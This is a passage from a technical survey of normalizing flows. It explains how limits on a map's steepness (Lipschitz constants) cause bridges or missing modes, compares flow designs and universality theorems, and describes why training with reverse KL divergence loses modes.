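A limit on steepness can lead to a missing mode through the training objective. Salmona and colleagues also bound the reverse KL from below, by comparing the probability $\beta$ that the model must put in a gap with the probability $\delta$ that the target has there:

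$$\mathrm{KL}(q,p) \;\ge\; \beta\log\frac{\beta}{\delta} + (1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{1-\delta}.$$

In the running example, the two overlapping Gaussians put probability $\delta = 0.00135$ on the interval from −1 to 1. A model with steepness capped at 4 and equal probability on either side of that interval must put at least 19.7% inside it, so its reverse KL is at least 0.81. The model that drops a mode needs a steepness of only 1 and has a reverse KL of 0.69, lower than that of any balanced model at this cap. At a cap of 10, the bound for balanced models falls to 0.25, which no longer rules out a balanced model with a lower reverse KL. Minimizing forward KL does not favor dropping a mode at either cap, because the model that does so has a forward KL of 15.3.

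Trained models can come close to these limits. Salmona and colleagues fitted GANs and VAEs to two Gaussians, and the models left about as little probability between the modes as their steepness allowed.

### Dense balls and sparse balls

*On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (Vérine, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds using balls instead of cuts. These bounds need no assumption about the target's support, and they also cover the inverse map. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of $g^{-1}$, and let $G_d(r)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions lies within $r$ of the origin.

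The dense-ball bound concerns a ball $B$ of radius $R$ in which the target has a lot of probability. The inverse map sends $B$ into a ball of radius $KR$ in noise space, and a ball of that radius holds the most Gaussian probability when its centre is the origin. The model therefore gives $B$ at most $G_d(KR)$, and

$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; P(B) - G_d(KR).$$

The sparse-ball bound concerns a ball of radius $R$ around $g(0)$, the output at the centre of the Gaussian. Every noise point within $R/L$ of the origin lands in this ball, so

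$$\mathrm{TV} \;\ge\; G_d(R/L) - P\big(B_R(g(0))\big).$$

If the target has two equal pieces, Vérine and colleagues expect $g(0)$ to fall roughly halfway between them, where the target has little or no probability. (Their formula for this case contains a distance $D$, which has to be half the gap for the formula to hold.)

The number of dimensions affects the two bounds in opposite ways. The middle column below is for an empty ball of radius 4 and a map with $L = 10$. The right-hand column is for a ball of radius ½ that holds half of the target, and an inverse map with $K = 2$.

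| Dimensions | Least total variation, sparse ball | Least total variation, dense ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.00000003 | 0.50 |

When the dimension $d$ is large, nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the origin. A small ball around the origin is then almost empty, so the sparse-ball bound becomes negligible. The bridge remains, because the noise points that $g$ sends into the gap form a slab through the Gaussian. For a balanced model with these values, that slab holds at least 31% of the probability in any number of dimensions. The isoperimetric bounds are therefore much stronger than the sparse-ball bound for separated modes, except in one dimension, where a ball and a slab are the same thing.

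The dense-ball bound becomes stronger as the dimension grows, because a map must contract space more to pack half of a Gaussian into a small ball. The bound describes a mode that comes out too spread out. This failure differs from a bridge or a missing mode, and it can occur with a single mode. The bound does not limit the running example, because the monotone map there stretches every distance.

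Dimension may still matter indirectly for separated modes. Salmona and colleagues point out that distances between real data points tend to grow with the number of dimensions, so the distance between modes and the steepness needed to keep them apart probably grow too.

### Where the map must be steep

A cap on steepness is a strong assumption. The slope of $g(z) = z^3$ grows without limit in the tails, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant. The bounds for capped maps therefore do not apply to it. However, a map for the running example has to be steep near zero, where the slope of $g$ is tiny.

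Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, removed the assumption. Their Theorem 5.1 requires $g$ to have a finite Lipschitz constant only near each point, with no common limit. Let $A$ be a region around one mode, let $U$ (the valley) be the points outside $A$ but less than $\Delta$ from it, and let the other mode lie beyond $U$. Let $b$ be the smaller of the model's probabilities for the two sides, and write $\|J_g(z)\|$ for the steepness of $g$ at the point $z$. Then

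$$\int_{g^{-1}(U)} \|J_g(z)\|\,d\mu(z) \;\ge\; \Delta\, I(b).$$

The left-hand side adds up the steepness over only the noise points that $g$ sends into the valley, weighted by their Gaussian probability. To prove the theorem, Tam and colleagues consider the outputs within distance $t$ of $A$, for each $t$ between 0 and $\Delta$. The noise points that produce these outputs form a region with probability between $b$ and $1-b$, so its boundary has Gaussian surface area at least $I(b)$. As $t$ increases, the boundary moves across the noise points that $g$ sends into the valley. Successive boundaries are close together where $g$ is steep and further apart where it is gentle, so adding up their areas over all $t$ gives the total steepness.

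If the valley in the running example is the interval from −1 to 1, then $\Delta = 2$ and the total is at least 0.80. An exact model sends only 0.135% of the Gaussian into the valley, so the average slope over those noise points must be at least 0.80/0.00135, or about 591. The monotone map's average slope over those points equals this minimum.

The total of 0.80 does not depend on how empty the valley is, and it grows only in proportion to the valley's width. The difficulty is that this steepness is concentrated on very few noise points, so averages that give more weight to large values grow much faster. For example, Tam and colleagues show that the mean squared slope of the monotone map grows at least as fast as $e^{D^2/8}/D$.

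Corollary 5.2 extends the theorem to approximate models. Suppose the target puts probability at least $w$ on each side of the valley and at most $\delta$ in it, and the model is within $\varepsilon$ of the target in total variation, with $\varepsilon < w$. Then the model puts at most $\delta + \varepsilon$ in the valley, and the total steepness there is at least $\Delta\,I(w-\varepsilon)$. In the running example, an error of 0.01 lowers the average slope that the bound requires from 591 to 70, and an error of 0.05 lowers it to 15. A very accurate model must therefore be extremely steep, but a less accurate one can have both modes and be much gentler.

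Tam and colleagues prove a similar result for every log-concave base, not only the Gaussian. A log-concave distribution is one whose log density is concave, such as a Laplace, logistic or uniform distribution. The constant changes with the base, but the steepness still grows without limit as the model improves and the probability in the valley between modes falls to zero.

### How many modes a map can reach

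With many modes, the noise space must contain many regions separated by some distance. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, studied this problem for robots that learn by imitating an expert. A robot may have several right actions in one situation, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and each is a mode. The paper counts a mode as represented if the model gives it a probability above some threshold $\tau$.

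Let $\Delta$ now be the smallest distance between any two modes. The noise regions that $g$ sends to different modes are then at least $\Delta/L$ apart. If each region grows by just under half that distance, the regions still do not overlap, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Applying the isoperimetric inequality to each enlarged region gives, for model probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$,

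$$\sum_{k=1}^m \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_k) + \frac{\Delta}{2L}\right) \;\le\; 1 .$$

The number $N$ of represented modes is therefore at most $1/\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \Delta/2L)$. Datres and colleagues use this inequality in their proof but then simplify it, and their Proposition 2 reads

$$N \;\le\; 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)| + 1\right)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta} \right\rfloor .$$

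It shows clearly that the limit depends on the ratio of steepness to separation, but the simplification loses a great deal. With modes 8 apart and a threshold of 1%:

| Steepness $L$ | Most modes, by the inequality in the proof | Most modes, by Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 2 | 137 |
| 5 | 15 | 341 |
| 10 | 36 | 682 |
| 100 | 89 | 6,814 |

Proposition 2 adds no information here once the steepness exceeds about 1.4, because no model can give more than 1% of its probability to each of a hundred modes. The inequality in the proof is stronger and stays informative throughout, but it too seldom forces a model to lose one of two modes. With a gap of 8, a map needs a steepness above 1.72 to give both modes more than 1%. Most of the other values in the table allow a dozen modes or more.

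What a gentle map cannot do is reach many modes without large bridges. Let $B$ be the probability that the model puts outside all the modes. Corollary 3 of Datres and colleagues is

$$L\,B \;\ge\; (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2}\,I(\tau).$$

For a given number of modes, halving the map's steepness doubles the minimum probability in the bridges between modes. This is called the trade-off between stretch and bridge. For 16 modes that are 8 apart, each with more than 1% of the probability, a map of steepness 10 must put at least 16% of its probability in bridges. If the modes are also equally probable, the inequality in the proof raises this minimum to 58%.

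More generally, for $m$ modes with equal probabilities that inequality gives

$$\text{precision} \;\le\; m\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1/m) - \frac{\Delta}{2L}\right).$$

With $\Delta = 8$ and $L = 10$, the limit is 0.69 for two modes, 0.32 for a hundred and 0.24 for a thousand. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* had proved that precision falls towards zero as the modes multiply or move apart, and in its experiments the maximum precision was close to zero with 25 modes at a distance of 27. In the form that Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, give for a large number of modes, the limit is

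$$e^{-\Delta^2/(8L^2)}\; e^{-(\Delta/L)\sqrt{(\log m)/2}},$$

which agrees with the formula above when $m$ is large. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so the cost of each additional mode soon becomes small.

Issenhuth and colleagues also asked how a generator should arrange its noise space. The best division of a Gaussian into three equal parts is a propeller, made of three flat boundaries that meet at equal angles. In the plane, those boundaries carry a total probability of 0.60 per unit of thickness, compared with 0.73 for two parallel cuts. Milman and Neeman proved in 2022 that a similar arrangement is best for any number of equal parts up to one more than the number of noise dimensions. When Issenhuth and colleagues trained a GAN on three classes of handwritten digits with three noise dimensions, it divided its noise space in a way that was close to the propeller. Extra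 noise dimensions can therefore make bridges somewhat smaller when there are three or more modes, but not when there are two.

Datres and colleagues looked for the trade-off on four simulated navigation tasks, using flow-matching models, which turn noise into actions by following a learned velocity field. They estimated the steepness between modes and divided it by the distance between them. On the tasks with two and four modes, the ratios were 7.9 and 17.7, bridges were negligible, and the robot succeeded in at least 99% of attempts. On the two tasks with 16 modes, the ratios were 2.6 and 1.7, large parts of the noise between modes produced invalid routes, and the success rates were 47% and 41%. The models still represented all 16 modes on one of these tasks and 15 on the other. The evidence is limited because there were only four tasks and they also differed in difficulty, but the failures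 were mostly bridges, as the inequality would suggest.

### Bridges, total error and the count of modes

The precision bounds, the sparse-ball bound and the theorem of Tam and colleagues limit bridges, but only for a model that already has substantial probability on both sides of a gap, so they do not apply to a model that drops a mode. Corollary 5 of Salmona and colleagues and the dense-ball bound limit total error, so they cannot distinguish a missing mode from a bridge or a mode of the wrong width. Only the bound of Datres and colleagues directly limits the number of modes, and for two well-separated modes it requires a mode to be lost only if the map is hardly steeper than the identity. For steeper maps, limited steepness forces an error, but the error could be either a bridge or a missing mode.

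## Which flow designs are limited in this way?

Among the common designs, only residual flows require the designer to set a limit on the map's steepness before training. In the other designs, training can in principle make the map as steep as the target requires. The table gives the steepness in the direction from noise to data.

| Design | Largest steepness of one layer | Cap fixed before training? |
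|---|---|---|
| Residual, contraction factor $c$ | $1/(1-c)$ | Yes |
| Additive coupling | Finite, grows with the slope of the shift network | Only if the designer limits that slope |
| Affine coupling | No finite limit | No |
| Spline coupling | Finite, grows as the bins get narrower | Only if the designer limits the bins and the network that sets them |
| Affine autoregressive, including transformer flows | No finite limit | No |
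| Continuous, run for time $T$ | $e^{KT}$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity | Only if the designer limits $K$ |

### Residual flows

A residual flow is a chain of blocks $x \mapsto x + f(x)$, where $f$ is a neural network whose Lipschitz constant is at most some $c$ below 1, the contraction factor. The blocks usually run from data to noise, and the model generates samples by inverting them. A block can shrink the distance between two points, but only so far:

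$$\|x + f(x) - y - f(y)\| \;\ge\; \|x-y\| - \|f(x)-f(y)\| \;\ge\; (1-c)\,\|x-y\|.$$

The inverse of a block therefore stretches distances by at most $1/(1-c)$. For $k$ blocks the factors multiply, so the generative map satisfies

$$L \le \frac{1}{(1-c)^k}.$$

With a contraction factor of $c = 0.5$, ten blocks allow a steepness of at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The running example, with two modes 8 standard deviations apart, requires 2,981. Eleven blocks allow at most 2,048 and twelve allow 4,096, so an exact match requires at least twelve. For modes $D$ standard deviations apart, the required steepness is $e^{D^2/8}$, so the minimum number of blocks is $D^2/(8\ln\frac{1}{1-c})$, rounded up, which grows with the square of the distance between the modes.

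| Contraction factor | Blocks for an exact match, $D=8$ | Blocks for a total variation error of 0.01, $D=8$ | Blocks for an exact match, $D=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These block counts are minimums, and they depend on two design details. If the blocks run from noise to data instead, the cap is $(1+c)^k$, and with $c = 0.5$ the running example needs twenty blocks. Many implementations also put a learned rescaling between blocks. On a line, a generative block with $c = 0.5$ has slopes between ⅔ and 2, so its steepest slope is at most three times its gentlest, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio. The exact map has slopes from 1 to 2,981, so with free rescaling the minimum falls from twelve blocks to eight.

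Schönlieb and Iske (2026), in *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows*, trained residual flows of 100 blocks on targets in the plane and varied the contraction factor. On a target made of separate squares, the total variation error was about 0.30 with a factor of 0.1 and 0.09 with a factor of 0.95. Even a factor of 0.1 allows a steepness of about 38,000 over 100 blocks. But a map reaches that cap only if every block stretches the same points as much as it can, and the trained blocks evidently did not, so a flow with a high cap can still learn a map that is too gentle.

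Most of the errors in these experiments were bridges. At low contraction factors, the flows joined regions that should have been separate. On concentric rings, even the steepest flows left a small gap in every ring, like the horseshoe described earlier. Steeper flows also sometimes did worse. On a target of two interlocking crescents, the error was smallest at a factor of 0.5 and almost three times as large at 0.95.

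### Coupling flows

A coupling layer splits the coordinates into two groups. It passes one group, $b$, through unchanged, and applies an increasing function to each coordinate $a$ of the other group. A neural network computes the parameters of that function from $b$. To invert the layer, the model runs the same network on $b$, which it still has, and undoes the function. Successive layers change different groups. The simplest versions are

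$$a \mapsto a + t(b) \quad\text{(additive)}, \qquad a \mapsto e^{s(b)}\,a + t(b) \quad\text{(affine)}.$$

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that an additive layer has a finite Lipschitz constant in both directions if the network $t$ has one, while an affine layer with a varying scale does not. The derivative of the affine output with respect to $b$ contains the term $a\,s'(b)\,e^{s(b)}$, which grows without limit as $a$ grows. Over any bounded region, however, the affine layer's Lipschitz constant is finite.

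An additive layer's constant is finite but not fixed, because training can make $t$ steeper. For example, in the plane let

$$g(z_1, z_2) = (z_1,\; z_2 + t(z_1)),$$

where $t$ is −4 for clearly negative $z_1$, 4 for clearly positive $z_1$, and rises in a straight ramp in between. The outputs form two clumps, each with half of the probability. If the ramp has a slope of about 320, it carries only 1% of the probability.

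Additive layers have a different limitation. They preserve volume, so the density at an output equals the density at the noise point it came from. In the example above, the model's highest density is therefore at the image of $z = 0$, halfway between the two clumps, in the middle of a very thin bridge. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that a smooth flow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere has exactly as many density peaks as its base. A Gaussian base has one peak, so such a flow cannot give each clump its own.

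They also derive a lower bound on the forward KL of any such flow. The best volume-preserving map matches regions in order of density, sending the densest noise to the densest part of the target and so on down to the least dense. The size of the bound depends on the target. For two round Gaussians in the plane, far apart and equal in width and weight, it is practically zero. If their weights are 90% and 10%, it is about 0.025. The best flow's density is then 22% too low at the peak of the large mode and 50% too high at the peak of the small one, but the small mode still gets 10.6% of the probability. So the theorem rules out an accurate density but gives little reason to expect missing modes.

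Affine layers remove this restriction because they change volume by different amounts in different places. But for a given $b$, an affine layer only shifts and rescales $a$, so if the distribution of $a$ has one peak, it still has one afterward. On a line, where there is no second group of coordinates, a flow of affine layers always produces a single Gaussian. In the plane it can produce two modes, but only by making one coordinate depend on the other and then mixing them.

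Spline layers avoid the detour. They divide an interval into bins and use a smooth increasing curve through the bin edges, so one layer can bend a single coordinate into two modes. In the running example, a bin that maps noise between −0.0017 and 0.0017 to outputs between −1 and 1 has an average slope of about 590. If bins must be at least 0.01 wide, the average slope of a bin with that output range can be at most 200. Outside the interval the curve is usually a straight line, which keeps the layer well behaved for extreme inputs. *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) recommends rational-quadratic splines because the upper and lower bounds on their slope are similar when the input is large.

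### Autoregressive and transformer flows

An autoregressive flow transforms each coordinate using all the coordinates before it. The flows that have made the approach competitive for images since 2024 are of this type. TARFlow, the best known of them, cuts an image into patches and runs a transformer over the sequence. As Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Normalizing Flow Maps*, each block generates entry $j$ by

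$$x_j = z_j\, e^{\alpha(x_{<j})} + \mu(x_{<j}),$$

where the transformer computes the log-scale $\alpha$ and the shift $\mu$ from the earlier entries. The next block usually runs through the sequence in reverse order.

This is an affine layer with more options for what the scale can depend on, so the same argument shows that it has no finite Lipschitz constant in general. It can also become steep without extreme settings. The image models of Ruscio and colleagues have eight blocks, so an average log-scale of 1 per block stretches a coordinate by $e^8 = 2{,}981$, exactly the factor required in the running example. Therefore, if a transformer flow misses a mode, the reason is not a built-in cap on steepness.

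Within one block, each entry is still a shifted and rescaled Gaussian once the earlier entries are known. The first entry has no earlier entries, so the block gives it a single Gaussian distribution whatever the target. It can have two modes only if another block processes it in a different position. Replacing the affine formula with a spline also removes this restriction.

### Continuous flows

A continuous flow follows the velocity field of a neural ODE for a time $T$. If the velocities of two points never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between them, that distance can grow by a factor of at most $e^{KT}$. The running example needs $KT \ge 8$, and an ordinary neural network can learn a field with $K = 8$. For modes 10 apart, $KT$ must be at least 12.5.

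The stretching can be calculated exactly for the flow that belongs to a diffusion process, which Schönlieb and Iske study. The diffusion process gradually shrinks the data towards zero and adds noise. The running example remains a mixture of two Gaussians of variance 1, while their means shrink to $\pm 4e^{-t/2}$. Running the flow from noise back to data stretches space at the midpoint at a rate of $8e^{-t}$. This rate adds up to 8 over all times, so the total steepness is $e^8$, which is again the minimum. Half of the 8 builds up in the last 0.69 units of time before the flow reaches the data, when the modes are already well apart. A continuous flow thus builds up the steepness over time, but the total it needs is the same.

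### What the universality theorems promise

A family of models is universal if, for every target in some broad class, it contains a sequence of models that converges to the target. Even under weak convergence, the model's probability for each mode approaches the target's, so a universal family can recover every mode of such a target. Three results show that coupling flows are universal, but in quite different senses.

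Teshima and colleagues showed in 2020 that coupling flows can approximate any smooth invertible map, which implies weak convergence. In 2021 Koehler and colleagues showed that three affine coupling blocks can come as close as desired to any target in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Both guarantees hold only on a bounded region. Draxler and colleagues point out that both constructions also rely on shifts that approximate step functions, like the ramp above as it becomes vertical. In Koehler's construction the scale factors also shrink towards zero, and three blocks suffice because each can be arbitrarily steep.

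Those scale factors are also constants, so Koehler's flow preserves volume up to a constant factor and cannot be universal in KL divergence. It can still be universal in Wasserstein distance, because very fine-scale errors in density barely change that distance. *Constructive conditional normalizing flows* (Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet, 2026) gives a simple example of such errors. The map $x + \alpha h \sin(2\pi x/h)$ on a circle moves no point by more than $\alpha h$, so it approaches the identity as $h$ shrinks. But it still alternately squeezes and stretches space, and it changes a uniform distribution by $2\alpha$ in total variation distance. That change can be as large as 0.32, even though no mode is gained or lost.

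Draxler and colleagues' own theorem uses well-conditioned blocks, meaning that each block and its inverse have a steepness below some fixed limit. The target must be continuous and positive everywhere, with a finite mean and variance. Their proof builds the flow one block at a time, working from data to noise. Each new block rotates the space and then does the most useful thing an affine layer can do: it shifts and rescales the active coordinates so that, for every value of the passive ones, their mean moves towards 0 and their variance towards 1. Without a limit on steepness, this lowers the forward KL by

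$$\frac12 \sum_i \mathbb E_b\big[\,m_i(b)^2 + \sigma_i(b)^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i(b)^2\,\big],$$

where $m_i(b)$ and $\sigma_i(b)^2$ are the mean and variance of active coordinate $i$ given $b$. The total of all these gains cannot exceed the KL at the start, so the gains must shrink to zero. And if no rotation allows any further gain, the distribution is already a standard Gaussian.

Suppose the two modes of the running example lie along one axis of the plane, with an independent standard Gaussian along the other. A first block that rescales the axis of separation reduces the variance along it from 17 to 1 and lowers the KL by 6.58. The remaining 0.72 comes from the two-peaked shape, which no shift or rescaling along that axis can change, so the next block has to rotate the plane first. A spline layer could remove both parts of the KL at once, and Draxler and colleagues show that more flexible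 layers can in general reduce the KL more per block for this reason. Since they can also reproduce affine layers, they are universal too.

The theorem leaves open much of what a practitioner would want to know:

- Depth: it gives no number of blocks for a given accuracy.
- Steepness: the limit applies to each block, and the whole flow may still become as steep as it likes. With blocks limited to a factor of 2, the running example again needs at least twelve.
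- Convergence: the proof shows that the gain from an extra block goes to zero. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that the KL does too, and it did in their experiment, but they have not proved it.
- Training: the proof takes the best possible block at every step, for the exact target. An optimiser working from a finite sample has no such guarantee, and one minimising reverse KL is not even following the same procedure.

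For continuous flows, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet bound the size of the model. Their velocity field is a single artificial neuron whose weights jump at certain times, and the number of jumps corresponds to depth. They can approximate any smooth invertible map, and the distribution it produces, to within an error $\varepsilon$. For an arbitrary map in $d$ dimensions, their construction needs at best on the order of $1/\varepsilon^d$ jumps, or ten billion for an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions. For a smoother class of maps, the number grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the constant in front grows exponentially with the square root of the energy needed to move the points, and a steeper map needs more energy. These are upper bounds from particular constructions, so a trained flow may need far fewer jumps.

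Schönlieb and Iske settle whether bi-Lipschitz maps are too restrictive in themselves. For every probability density and every $\varepsilon > 0$, they prove that some bi-Lipschitz map turns a Gaussian into a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the target in $L^1$ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The argument has three steps:

1. Cut off the far tails of the target and blur it slightly with Gaussian noise. This changes the density by as little as desired.
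2. Run the diffusion flow on the blurred target for a finite time. Blurring bounds the slope of the score at every moment, so the flow has finite steepness in both directions.
3. Let the flow run long enough that the result is almost a standard Gaussian. Starting from an exact Gaussian and reversing the flow then gives almost the blurred target.

The steepness is finite for every $\varepsilon$ but may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. By the theorem of Cornish and colleagues, it must grow without bound if the target is in separate pieces. The limits in the previous section therefore come from requiring more accuracy while the cap on steepness stays fixed. Schönlieb and Iske also prove convergence in forward KL for a finite mixture of Gaussians with a common covariance. Their result concerns maps in general, however, and does not show that a particular network can learn them.

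### The numerical cost of a steep map

A steep map magnifies rounding errors. Suppose a flow converts a data point to noise with a rounding error $\delta$, and then converts it back with a further error $\delta_2$. Behrmann and colleagues bound the distance between the original and the reconstruction by

$$L\,\|\delta\| + \|\delta_2\|,$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the generative map. Single-precision arithmetic rounds a number near 1 by up to 0.00000006. With $L = 2{,}981$ this becomes an error of at most 0.0002, which hardly matters. For modes 12 apart, the required steepness is 66 million and the error can reach 3.9, several times the width of a mode. Half precision, with a rounding error of up to 0.0005, already allows an error of 1.5 in the running example.

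The damage need not be widespread. In the running example, the exact map is steep only for noise that lands in the gap, where there is almost no data, and points inside the modes are reconstructed accurately. Maximum likelihood also penalizes stretching by a generative map at the training points, because stretching lowers their density. Behrmann and colleagues note that this protection does not extend beyond the training data.

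Their experiments used a copy of Glow, an affine coupling flow for images, already trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Glow converted images to noise and back, reconstructing CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. The reconstruction overflowed to infinity on every image of random noise, 37% of texture images and 25% of photographs of places. A residual flow never overflowed. Its average error was larger than Glow's on CIFAR-10 but smaller on the photographs of places, even excluding those on which Glow overflowed. An affine flow trained on faces also produced undefined pixels in some of its own samples.

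Limiting the steepness of each layer can leave a flow's test likelihood almost unchanged. When Behrmann and colleagues restricted the scale factors of an affine flow so that no layer could enlarge a coordinate more than twofold during generation, the model's samples became stable. Its test score on CIFAR-10 was 3.50 bits per dimension, against 3.51 for the unrestricted flow and 3.55 for an additive one (lower is better). Losing a rare mode would barely change this average likelihood, so the score does not show that the restricted flow covers the modes equally well.

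Numerical failure is still a practical concern. Ruscio and colleagues explain that current transformer flows train on images with added noise, partly to prevent loss of invertibility, and then remove the noise from the samples in a separate step. In the running example, adding noise of standard deviation 1 lowers the map's required steepness from 2,981 to 77. But the flow's exact density then describes the noisy images, and the denoising step has no exact density formula.

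Ruscio and colleagues wanted exact densities for clean images. One of their models, which learns by regression instead of maximum likelihood, is invertible in theory but lost its inverse numerically. They recovered the inverse by adding noise at the start of training, gradually reducing it to zero, and generating samples in double precision. They attribute the failure to the regression objective and the way the model parametrises its output, so it is not evidence that separating modes made the map too steep. A transformer flow that they trained by maximum likelihood on clean images kept its inverse but still produced poor samples.

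## Do modes vanish because a flow cannot represent them or because training loses them?

Researchers disagree. Tam and colleagues attribute the trouble with separated modes to the target itself "rather than particular neural network architectures or training procedures". *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) concludes that mode collapse is "not a by-product of insufficient model expressivity" and attributes it to the optimisation. (Variational inference means fitting a model to an energy function, usually by minimising reverse KL.) Both groups trained flows with reverse KL on a mixture of two Gaussians and saw one Gaussian disappear.

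### From a steepness cap to a missing mode

A cap on steepness forces an error, but the training objective decides whether that error is a bridge or a missing mode. Take a target with two equally likely modes and a valley between them that is 8 wide and holds 0.001 of the probability. Suppose that the map's steepness is at most $L$ and that the model gives both sides of the valley the same probability. Noise points that $g$ sends to opposite sides are then at least $8/L$ apart, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality the valley receives at least

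$$\beta = 1 - 2\,\Phi(-4/L).$$

Putting this $\beta$ and a target probability of $\delta = 0.001$ into the reverse KL bound of Salmona and colleagues gives:

| Cap on steepness | Least probability in the valley | Least reverse KL, both modes equal | Reverse KL with one mode dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.1% | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 15.9% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.2% | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The last column assumes that a map within the cap can produce a single mode. For a Gaussian mode with variance 1, a steepness of 1 is enough. So if the cap is below about 19, the model that drops a mode has a lower reverse KL than any balanced model.

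The same conclusion holds for models that split probability unequally between the modes. With a cap of 10, the same argument shows that such a model can get its reverse KL down to 0.69 only if it assigns the smaller mode about 0.1% of the probability or less, which for most purposes means the mode is missing.

At higher caps the bound no longer rules out balanced models, but a lower bound cannot prove that a good one exists, so we need an explicit example. Two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 14.2 apart have a valley like the one above. A map that crosses this valley with a slope of 100 and otherwise follows the target has a reverse KL of about 0.28, well below the 0.69 from dropping a mode. A slope of 50 is already enough to get below 0.69, while an exact match would need a slope of about 80 billion. Covering both modes therefore starts to give a lower reverse KL than dropping one at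 slopes far too small to match the target exactly.

Forward KL has no such switch. In the same example, the model that drops a mode has a forward KL of about 50, while a single broad Gaussian, produced by a linear map of slope 7.2, has a forward KL of 1.28. The Gaussian is a poor model because it puts an enormous bridge of probability between the modes, but it covers both.

These comparisons concern the best model at each cap. They say nothing about whether an optimiser finds it.

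### A flow that recovers a mode in new coordinates

Tam and colleagues offer direct experimental support for the expressivity explanation. They fitted a four-layer RealNVP, a widely used affine coupling flow, to an equal mixture of two round Gaussians in the plane, with means at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and a standard deviation of 0.65. The flow missed one of the modes completely. The means are 31 standard deviations apart, so an exact map needs a steepness of about $10^{51}$, which is too large for single-precision arithmetic.

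They then changed the coordinates of the target before training. Given rough locations for the modes, they replaced each coordinate $x$ by $\Psi(x)$, where $\Psi$ is an increasing function with slope

$$\Psi'(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(d(x)-r,\,0)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

in the region around and between the given locations, and slope 1 outside it. Here $d(x)$ is the distance to the nearest given location. Within $r$ of a location the slope is 1, so the modes keep their shape. Further away the slope falls towards zero, which squeezes the empty space, and a smaller $h$ squeezes it harder. The flow learns to produce the squeezed target, and the inverse of $\Psi$, a fixed function, stretches its samples back.

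With the values used in the experiment ($r = 0.975$ and $h = 0.585$), the means are 3.7 apart instead of 20, and the steepness that the learned part needs for an exact match falls from $10^{51}$ to about 2,600. After this change, the flow recovered both modes. Tam and colleagues also prove that, for two Gaussians of variance 1, the required steepness stays below a fixed limit however far apart the modes are, as long as the given locations are accurate enough and $h$ is less than 1.

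The expressivity explanation predicts this result, but the change of coordinates also makes the optimiser's task easier. The paper's supplement shows that the objective was reverse KL, and the flow no longer has to find the modes because Tam and colleagues supplied their locations. A flow usually starts close to the identity map, so its first samples follow a standard Gaussian. In the original coordinates, practically none of these samples fall near a mode. In the new coordinates, the modes are at about −1.8 and 1.8, and 22% of the first samples land within one standard deviation of a mode along the axis that joins them. In a batch of 512, the size used here, that is more than a hundred samples, split about equally between the modes.

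The steepness of $10^{51}$ also overstates the slope needed to improve on the original failure. By the same calculation as for the valley above, a map that crosses the gap with a slope of about 400 would have a lower reverse KL than the model that drops a mode. Tam and colleagues did not test whether their flow could reach such a slope. The flow was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units in each network, and they trained it for 800 updates. They show one picture for each set of coordinates and report no collapse rate over repeated runs.

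These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the expressivity explanation, in which the map isn't steep enough in practice even though its design allows it to be. For example, a flow that starts near the identity has a steepness near 1, and at that stage covering both modes of a well-separated target gives a higher reverse KL than dropping one. Training may therefore drop a mode early and be unable to recover it later, when the map could be steep enough to cover both. In that case, limited expressivity and training would each explain part of the loss.

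### Why reverse KL does not bring a lost mode back

To see why recovery is hard, consider how training moves the samples. Hertrich and Gruhlke (2025), in *Importance Corrected Neural JKO Sampling*, describe the steepest descent of several divergences as a velocity at every point of space. For reverse KL, a sample at $x$ moves with velocity

$$v(x) = \nabla\log p(x) - \nabla\log q(x),$$

where $p$ is the target and $q$ the model. The first term pulls samples towards higher target density and the second pushes them away from one another. For a flow with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the loss is an average of this velocity over the model's own samples:

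$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p) = -\,\mathbb E_z\big[\,v(g(z))\cdot\partial_\theta g(z)\,\big].$$

In the running example, with modes at −4 and 4, suppose that the model is the right-hand Gaussian alone. Then

$$v(x) = -\frac{8}{1+e^{8x}}.$$

At $x = 0$ the velocity is $-4$, a strong pull to the left. At $x = 2$ it is about $-9 \times 10^{-7}$, and at $x = 4$ about $-10^{-13}$. Nearly all the samples are in the region where the pull is negligible, and the average pull over the whole model is 0.0004. So the gradient is nonzero, but almost all of it comes from very rare samples that a batch of ordinary size will usually not contain.

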